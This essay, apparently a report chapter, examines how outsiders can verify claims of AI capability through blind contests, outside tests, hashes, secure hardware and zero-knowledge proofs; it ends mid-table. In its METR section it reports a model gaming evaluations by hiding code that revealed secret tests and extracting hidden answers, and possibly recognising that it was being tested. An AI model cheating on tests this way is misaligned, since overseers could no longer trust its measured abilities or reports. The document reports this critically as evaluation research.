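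A developer can seal forecasts in the same way and open them later, but everyone has to wait for the events, and it takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck. Suppose a company claims that its system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the best human forecasters manage 70%. If the system gets 80 out of 100 right, the likelihood ratio for 80% accuracy over 70% is (0.8/0.7)^80 × (0.2/0.3)^20, or about 13. After 160 correct answers out of 200, it is about 170. This assumes that the questions are unrelated; a hundred questions about the same election would provide much less evidence.

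A company could also cheat by sealing many sets of forecasts and opening only the best one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a company that sealed them all could later open the correct set and show a perfect score without any skill. Outsiders should choose the questions and insist on a single sealed answer to each.

In laboratory science, some parts of a claim are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the right genetic database can confirm that the repeats in Anthropic's enzyme system exist, but finding out what they do will take experiments. A regular contest called CASP makes protein-structure predictions quick to check. Its organisers collect structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and competitors try to predict them. Because the experiments are already done, the organisers can score a prediction almost at once. This blind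 assessment showed that an earlier version of AlphaFold was accurate.

Most laboratory claims can't be checked against a hidden answer, so another group has to repeat the work. A developer can help by choosing predictions that are cheap to test, such as whether a newly designed protein folds into the intended shape, and by sending the design to several independent laboratories before running the experiment itself. Medical claims take much longer to verify. Outsiders will need at least five years to confirm that a new drug improves five-year survival, however good the AI is.

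## Tests set and run by outsiders

Almost none of a transformative AI's work would be as easy to check as a Lean proof. To test a company's claim that its system can run a laboratory or write any program a business needs, outsiders have to give the system many such tasks and count how often it succeeds. In an outside test, people who don't work for the developer choose the tasks, run the system on them and score the results.

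A good outside test is mainly evidence of ability, because it counts failures as well as successes. The test in the earlier worked example was powerful because only 2% of companies without the AI would pass it. Each condition in the table either keeps that percentage low by ruling out another way to score well, or makes the score easier to interpret.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
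| The developer has never seen the test items, which form a held-out set. | The model may have learned the answers in training. |
| Outsiders run the system. | Staff could help the model, repeat a bad run or use a stronger version than the one they describe. |
| The organisers fix the tasks, time limits and scoring beforehand. | Someone who has seen the answers could pick the scoring rule that flatters them. |
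| Every system runs in the same harness. | A better harness can look like a better model. |
| People have attempted the same tasks under similar conditions. | Nobody can tell whether 40% is a good score. |
| The organisers report every attempt. | A developer could publish one lucky pass and hide 29 failures. |
| The testers don't need the developer's money, or its permission to publish. | They may soften a bad result or never release it. |

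Hardly any real test meets all seven conditions. A test that fails to meet one can still be convincing if that flaw couldn't plausibly explain the result.

### What sixty passes prove

Suppose an evaluator draws 60 bookkeeping tasks at random from a large pool that the developer has never seen, and the system passes all of them. If the system's true failure rate were *p*, it would pass all 60 with probability (1 − *p*)^60. For a failure rate of 5%, that is about 4.6%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* passes and no failures put this upper limit at 3/*n*. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 passes with no failures.

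The limit applies only to tasks like those in the pool. If one task in a hundred involves a fraudulent invoice, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 does. The system could then miss every fraud and still get a perfect score. A company that used it to look for fraud could not rely on the evaluator's 5% limit. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, and sixty versions of the same invoice would provide little more evidence than one.

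Even a 5% failure rate per task can be too high. A project that needs twenty tasks done in a row succeeds only 36% of the time if nobody catches the mistakes.

### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

The best model of an outside test is CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that computational biologist John Moult co-founded in 1994. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to compute the shape from the chain. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers published ambitious claims, but their methods tended to fail when other scientists tried them on other proteins, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. CASP was set up to find out which methods worked.

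*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how CASP's fourteenth round worked. The organisers sent out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures weren't yet public, and competitors usually had three weeks to submit their predictions. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team had made each one. CASP published all the predictions and analyses.

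The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.) The main score, which runs from 0 to 100, is the average of these four percentages. A score above 90 counts as roughly as accurate as an experiment, because experiments have errors too.

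In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries took part in CASP14. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*) and exceeded 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. On moderately difficult proteins, it scored around 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. Another group beat it on only four targets.

Biologists believed the result within days, with good reason. The structures were unpublished, so DeepMind couldn't have trained on them, and it had no say in which proteins the organisers picked. Thirteen earlier rounds had shown what good and bad scores looked like, so everyone could see how large the jump was.

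The jump was so large that the organisers worried about cheating. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, had a test case. His laboratory had X-ray data on a protein but had failed for ten years to work out its structure. Nobody knew the structure, so nobody could have leaked it to DeepMind. Lupas told Scientific American that AlphaFold 2's prediction let his team make sense of the data in half an hour.

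CASP didn't meet one of the conditions in the table, because DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 itself. Researchers took week-long turns checking the predictions, and the team occasionally stepped in. For a chain of 2,180 amino acids, they predicted some sections separately and fed them back into the system as templates. Jumper and colleagues disclosed these interventions and reported that an improved version did equally well without them. The staff didn't know the answers, and no expert could have worked out dozens of structures to that accuracy by hand. Their help could explain a few points on a few proteins, but not the size of the lead. Entries were anonymous, but Lupas, like most people, guessed that "group 427" was DeepMind. This left little room for favouritism, because the scores were computed from distances between atoms.

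Experts accepted the result before they knew exactly how the system worked. DeepMind's talk at the CASP conference gave less detail than the organisers expected, and DeepMind didn't publish a full description until July 2021, more than seven months later. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention that the delay caused controversy. But the dispute was about sharing the method, and hardly anyone doubted the accuracy of the predictions. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer that wants to keep its methods secret.

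The contest showed AlphaFold 2's ability on only one kind of problem, predicting the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold 2 did badly on a protein that fits together with 51 copies of itself, which distort its shape, and there was little progress that year on groups of proteins. Scientific American warns that "largely solved" applies to a specific benchmark, not to structural biology as a whole.

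### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, so a model couldn't have found the answers on the internet. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

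OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself and had paid for the problems, though readers of the o3 announcement could easily have taken it for an outside test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the details in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Under its contract, Epoch couldn't reveal OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

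In a reply to the LessWrong post, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company wouldn't train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept to it, but a company can gain from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of its model that does best on that sort of problem. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set (The Decoder).

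*OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI might have used a better harness, allowed the model more computing, or tested it on a smaller set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The different set is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To score 25% on the 180 problems, o3 would have had to solve 45. If Epoch's set included all 180, those 45 would have given o3 about 16% even if it failed the other 110.

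Another, simpler reason was that the public received a different version of o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another well-known benchmark, had tested a preview in December and found the released model significantly worse. OpenAI's 25% was probably accurate for a system that no customer could use. To prevent such confusion, a tester should record exactly which version it ran and how much computing each answer used.

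Epoch has since used the held-out problems to look for signs that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. There were only 53 problems in the second group, so the ten-point gap could easily be chance. On the hardest tier, the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25% of the rest. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had shown the same pattern, with 50% against 18% (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). These results are reassuring about cheating, but a held-out set of a few dozen problems can expose only a very large advantage.

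Unpublished problems aren't always new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The mathematician who set the problem hadn't known about the preprint.

A human baseline is also hard to establish. Epoch AI gathered about forty strong mathematics students and specialists at MIT, split them into eight teams and gave them four and a half hours to answer 23 FrontierMath questions. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer questions than the eight teams did between them. Whether the AI did better than people therefore depended on whether it was compared with the average team or with all eight combined.

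### Two gold-medal scores

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both claimed a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Each company's system solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. The problems were well suited to a test because the organisers had kept them secret until the contest, hundreds of students had attempted them under the same time limit, and about one contestant in nine won gold.

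The Olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked its answers independently and had to agree unanimously on each score. OpenAI announced its result two days before DeepMind did. Thang Luong of DeepMind objected that only the official graders had the marking guidelines, and that OpenAI would have won silver with one point less. He was right about the threshold, since OpenAI's score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold.

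A developer that picks its own graders can pick lenient ones, so DeepMind's score was better evidence at first. The difference soon stopped mattering much because OpenAI published its proofs, which any mathematician could check for gaps. A complete and correct proof gets seven points under any marking guidelines, so the guidelines matter most for incomplete answers. When a company publishes only the score, readers have to rely on the graders. xAI graded its own model's answers to the US Mathematical Olympiad without much transparency, a practice that Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* calls common.

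DeepMind's result was officially graded, but it was only partly an outside test. Both companies had run their own systems, and the Olympiad's organisers said they couldn't validate how the AI companies had obtained their proofs, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped. Six problems are also a small sample. A system that solves five of six could, within the usual 95% margin, have a true success rate on such problems as low as 42%.

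### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try things, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. It doesn't publish the games in its "semi-private" set, though it has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model.

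In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses that differed in what the model could remember. It reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. Astra's hidden reasoning stayed available from one request to the next, and the software compressed long conversations so that they still fitted. Its best score was 99.9%.

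A person tested under the Standard harness would repeatedly lose their memory mid-game and have to continue from a page of notes. Astra's memory affected its score more than its reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's features, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

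An outsider comparing Astra with another company's model should use Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the Standard harness understated Sol's ability, and the same memory features had tripled Sol's scores. Astra was far better than Sol, but much of the gap in those reports came from the harness.

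The 99.9% result is more relevant to a claim about what a system can do in the world, because customers will use the model with its memory features on. It is probably also fairer to compare with people's results, since people remembered the whole game as they played. With those features, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calculated the median only from players who finished each level, so the human standard was, if anything, a little high.

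ARC Prize published the scores and costs for both harnesses at all six levels of reasoning effort, so readers can easily see which results OpenAI chose to highlight. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but its public announcement said 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the final one is close to its result at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to its best run. The choice of run makes little difference on the harness OpenAI quoted, where scores range only from 96.7% to 99.9%, but it would matter a great deal on the Standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

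ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but didn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most important work lacks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and METR's time horizons

METR's tests are closer to real work. The organisation has more than 100 programming tasks, which take skilled people anywhere from a few minutes to about a day. It runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

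1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are for people. A model with a horizon of ten hours may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, or fail at it in minutes.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ enormously depending on how one scores cheating:

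| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had kept the answers from OpenAI, but the model obtained them during the test.

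METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this gives Sol about the same horizon as Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice for someone who wants to know how much honest work the model will deliver, but it probably understates what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work properly. Counting cheating as success is worse, since stealing the answer to a forty-hour task doesn't show that the model can do forty hours of programming. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave METR no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

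METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had given it.

OpenAI also had some control over the report. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change any of the report's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

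A developer can pay an outside tester without controlling what the tester publishes. xAI paid Epoch AI to run Grok 4 on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes its results however the model performs. Payment can still influence a tester who hopes for more work, but readers can expect to hear about a bad score. If a tester needs the developer's approval to publish, readers may never learn that the test was run.

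### When a system outgrows its test

METR could measure earlier models much more precisely. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the top of the interval was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top of the interval was eight times the bottom when METR counted cheating as failure, and nearly 900 times when it left out the cheating attempts. Tests tend to become less informative as systems improve.

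The most obvious problem is that testers run out of hard tasks. To measure a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, a tester needs tasks that it often fails. A model that passes nearly all of METR's tasks might have a horizon of two days or two months, and the data would look much the same. Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. At $100 an hour, having three programmers each complete ten 270-hour tasks would cost $810,000 and take each of them more than a year.

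Mistakes in the test also matter more near the top of the scale. A few wrong answer keys hardly change the results when models solve 5% of the problems, but they may account for most of the remaining failures when models solve 95%. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that errors in two of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, one a faulty grader and the other a faulty question, had been affecting scores. A published sample problem also contained an error, and several models got no credit for correctly solving it as printed. CASP had the same difficulty in 2020, when the best predictions for one protein fitted the raw laboratory data better than the laboratory's own structure did. The assessors could therefore no longer assume that a mismatch meant the prediction was wrong.

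The strongest models may also recognise that they are in a test. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test could appear weaker or safer than it is. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to have stopped cheating, because that model might have learned to hide it.

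These problems are awkward for the developer of a transformative AI, because the system would probably get full marks on every existing test. A perfect score would show only that the system is at least as good as the test can measure. To show how much better it is, the developer needs outsiders to find harder questions with reliable answers, and CASP's method is probably the best way to get them. At any time, some researchers have just finished long projects and haven't yet published the results. A panel of universities and companies could pose fifty research questions that they had just spent months answering, give the system the same starting materials, and compare its answers with theirs. The test wouldn't add the expense of the human research, which they would have done anyway.

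Such a test would need precautions that CASP didn't need in 2020. Researchers now use AI systems in their daily work, as Mario Rodríguez Mestre did when he gave Claude drafts of his dissertation, so an unpublished answer may already be on the developer's servers. The panel would have to choose projects whose staff had kept their results away from that developer's products. It would also need a way to judge answers that differed from the researchers' own, because a system better than the researchers would sometimes be right when they were wrong. For Lupas's protein, the X-ray data could show which answer was right. In fields without such independent evidence, experts would have to repeat part of the research.

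## Showing that the machine did the work without revealing how it was built

An outside test shows what a system can do when someone else sets the task. A developer may also want credit for something its system has already done, such as a proof or a new molecule. Outsiders then need to know the result's provenance, or how it came about. A perfectly sound result can have a disappointing history, and outsiders have to rule out at least four possibilities:

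- People supplied the decisive idea, perhaps in the wording of the prompt.
- Someone had already found the answer, and the model had seen it. This happened with the ten Erdős problems of October 2025, and part of the Navier–Stokes dispute was about whether OpenAI's models had seen other people's work.
- The developer tried thousands of problems and announced the one that worked.
- The work cost so much that nobody would pay to repeat it.

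Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that in much of the public evidence about AI and mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that companies frequently don't disclose how many attempts the AI made, how much human guidance and computing it used, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI built a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to supply this missing information. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and Comparator checks the answer against Epoch's own statement of the problem.

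In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), an AI system works alone in a published harness and gets one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch reports the outcome for every conjecture. Of five models, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four solved none.

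Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Someone describing these runs could choose among several true statements:

| True statement | Cost per solved problem | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Astra solved an Erdős problem for $47. | $47 | Five other solutions of the same problem cost more, and 63 conjectures defeated it. |
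| Astra solved five problems, and the cheapest successful runs cost $1,586 in all. | About $320 | Every failed attempt |
| With one attempt at each and $300 per attempt, Astra solved 2 of 68. | About $10,000 | Larger budgets produced more solutions. |
| Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of 68 for more than $220,000. | Over $44,000 | The attempts varied too much to compare Astra with other models. |
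| About 14 of 200 completed attempts succeeded. | Over $44,000 | Ten of the 14 were solutions of the same two problems. |

A mathematician wondering whether Astra would solve a similar problem tomorrow should use the 2-in-68 result, because Epoch fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Someone asking if Astra can solve such problems at all should look at the five. The $1,586 figure is useful to hardly anyone, because nobody knows beforehand which runs will succeed. Even if we include the repeat solutions, successful runs account for only about $4,600 of the $220,000.

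The budget limit also affects the score. In 1931 Erdős asked how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if no two subsets of them have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that it must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this during the benchmark run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at another model's prices, which were about half as high. The disproof actually cost $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch didn't count it. With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored three instead of two.

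Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar pair of figures for Anthropic's model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50, while the whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. They warn that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its model Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi considered this a fantastic result for $2,000 but wanted to add the cost of any failed attempts.

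Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch lists outside solutions separately and doesn't count them toward any model's score. A Lean proof of one of these conjectures is correct however many attempts it took, but a proof that took ten thousand attempts is much weaker evidence that the model can solve the next one.

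### Had someone already solved it?

Nobody had published a solution to any of the 68 conjectures when Epoch chose them, so Astra couldn't have copied one from the literature. But Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a famous problem can sometimes be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, and at first glance each set of solutions contained three distinct arguments. This is some evidence against memorisation, because a model reproducing a memorised argument would probably have given the same one every time.

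*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a much stricter experiment proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. In his "AlphaZero Test", a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. People proved that conjecture in the 1970s using deep theories, so success would be very strong evidence that a machine can create mathematics on its own. But the test is too strict for judging a commercial claim, because customers don't mind if a model draws on the literature, as human mathematicians do.

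### Logs, witnesses and the developer's own machines

The simplest evidence that the machine did the work is a full log of every prompt, the model's reasoning, the code it ran and all the failed attempts. A log of Anthropic's enzyme search, for example, would show whether its scientists had steered Claude toward the repeats. But the developer supplies the log, and could probably use an AI that can prove theorems to make a convincing fake. Reviewers can feed part of a log back into the model and see whether it continues in a similar way, although a model often gives slightly different answers to the same input. Publishing logs also helps rivals.

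A repeat run on a fresh problem, in front of witnesses, is better evidence because the developer can't prepare the answer. Repeating the original problem is less convincing, since the developer may have since trained the model on its solution. But even a very good system may fail most fresh problems. If Astra's true success rate on such conjectures is 2 in 68, the developer would need to try about 100 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success. At $300 each, that would cost about $30,000, which is very little for a company making such a claim.

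Finding 100 new problems of that quality would be harder than paying for them. The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never posted online. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems, and expert referees judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least one system gave passing answers to seven of the ten, typically for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, according to Tao.

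Witnesses can still be fooled. In the late eighteenth century, audiences watched a chess-playing machine called the Turk beat most of its opponents, unaware that a man sat inside it. Witnesses at a company's office see a screen, while the model runs in a data centre they may never visit, so a person could be writing the answers. They can make this much less plausible by setting, say, ten research problems in ten different fields and requiring answers overnight, because few companies could hide a team able to solve them all in that time.

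Letting outsiders run the system themselves on the developer's machines is better still. They can write the prompts, cut the connection to the outside world, count the attempts and keep the logs, without copying the weights or learning how the company trained the model. They still can't be sure that they are running the same system that produced the original result, unless they have some way to identify the weights without reading them.

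### Committing to a file without showing it

A hash can identify such a file, just as it can seal a bug report or a forecast. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

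A developer that has a proof but doesn't want to reveal it yet can use a hash as follows:

1. It puts the proof in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes the 64 characters somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper.
3. When it is ready, it publishes the file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of that file and compare it with the one in the newspaper. If they match, the developer had exactly this file on the day the newspaper came out.

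The random number prevents readers from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the word "true" or "false", a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.

The hash proves only that the file existed by that date. It would be just as valid if the proof in the file were stolen, false or written by a professor. As with sealed forecasts, a company can also publish hashes of a thousand guesses in different places and reveal only the guess that turns out to be right. Outsiders could not tell from that hash that the others existed.

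The remedy is to publish all the hashes in one list and eventually account for every entry. Anthropic (2026) does something like this with software flaws that it can't safely describe until the software's makers have fixed them. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. If the company withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the list with a note, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. Once Anthropic reveals a flaw, readers can download the file and check it against the hash.

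The ledger is weaker evidence about dates. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash, so a skeptic should rely on an independently saved copy of the page. The security company VulnCheck found that some software makers had apparently released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw, so someone else may have found those flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists technical details of the flaw among each file's contents, but no transcript of the model's work, so the hash can't show how much of the work Claude did.

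### Secure hardware

A hash of the weights identifies a model, but a developer could publish the hash of one model and run another. Some chips can help with this. They have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can then issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of what it ran:

1. The chip computes hashes of the software and the weights as they load.
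2. It runs the model on the input.
3. It signs a record of those hashes, the input and the output, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash of the weights with the one the developer published earlier.

If everything works, the outsider knows that these weights and this software turned this input into this output, and learns nothing else about the weights. The method also slows the model only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips.

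The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software that handles the model, and the chip's resistance to tampering. Relying on tamper resistance is a serious weakness here, because the developer owns the machine and has a reason to cheat. In October 2025, academic researchers showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and then forge attestations, including for work on Nvidia's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also find unsolved technical problems and suggest that countries may have to replace insecure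 chips.

For now, an attestation is convincing mainly if the machine is somewhere the developer can't tamper with it, or if outsiders have watched it throughout the run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that a model with specific secret weights produced a specific output, and nobody would need to trust the chip.

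Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a checker can verify the result without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a developer claims that table *A* times table *B* equals table *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ, provided that *r* comes from a large enough range and the developer had to commit to *C* before *r* was picked. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes 300 million multiplications instead of the trillion needed for the ordinary calculation.

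The checker in this example needs to see *A*, which might contain the secret weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead commits to the weights with something like a hash and answers the random challenges in disguised form. The checker learns that the answers are consistent but can't work out the weights from them. The checker still has to trust the cryptography, the software that produces and checks the proof, and that the committed weights belong to the model the developer is making claims about.

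These proofs still take a long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for GPT-2 to under 25 seconds, well over a hundred times faster than earlier systems. But GPT-2 is a tiny model from 2019 that an ordinary computer can run in a fraction of a second. Astra worked on one of its Erdős proofs for 16 hours, which would involve an enormous number of passes through a much larger model.

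A developer could save money by committing to the whole record and proving only the steps that outsiders pick at random. If it had faked 100 out of 10,000 steps, checking 300 would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. But a single faked step would be caught only 3% of the time, which matters because one good idea from a mathematician might be all the help the model needed.

### A proven computation can still be a trick

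Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a stated computation gave a stated output, but not that the system is capable. A program that only prints a stored proof of the Riemann hypothesis would pass both checks. So would a model that the company had already trained on the answer, or one whose prompt contained a mathematician's best idea for proving it.

Outsiders can prevent these tricks by controlling the order of events. Suppose a developer publishes a hash of its weights and harness on Monday. On Tuesday a panel chooses fifty fresh problems, writes the prompts itself and fixes the number of attempts. The developer then has to show, with an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, that the hashed system produced every answer, including the wrong ones. This stops the developer from training the model on the problems after seeing them, adding hints to the prompts or leaving out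 failures. The cryptography would show that the score belonged to Monday's model, but any evidence of ability would come from how hard the problems were and how many the system solved.

If the developer lets the panel sit at its machines, inspect the network cables and run the tests, most of this technology is unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that in treaties between countries, physical access can often replace technical safeguards that aren't ready yet. A developer that wants to convince experts this year should therefore probably shift spending from cryptography to physical access.

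## Inviting reviewers into the company

A company that lets outsiders sit at its machines can go further and open its records to them. In an invited review, the developer admits outsiders to systems, documents or staff that the public can't see, and the outsiders report what they conclude. Three questions separate this from an outside test and from a briefing:

| | Who chooses the questions? | What may the outsiders see? | Who controls publication? |
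|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | The testers | The system's work on tasks they set | The testers, unless they have signed this right away |
| Invited review | Both sides, by negotiation | Unreleased models, logs, internal data and staff | The reviewers write the report, but the company can usually remove parts of it |
| Briefing | The company | Whatever the company presents | The company |

Many real cases combine features of inside and outside review. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly an outside test, but METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text. OpenAI invited the academics who are reviewing the exponential time hypothesis proofs, though anyone can read the papers they are judging.

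The public gets the reviewers' conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, so readers need to know how much the reviewers themselves had to take on trust.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for outside reviews. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies on fewer assumptions. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

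| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Length and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
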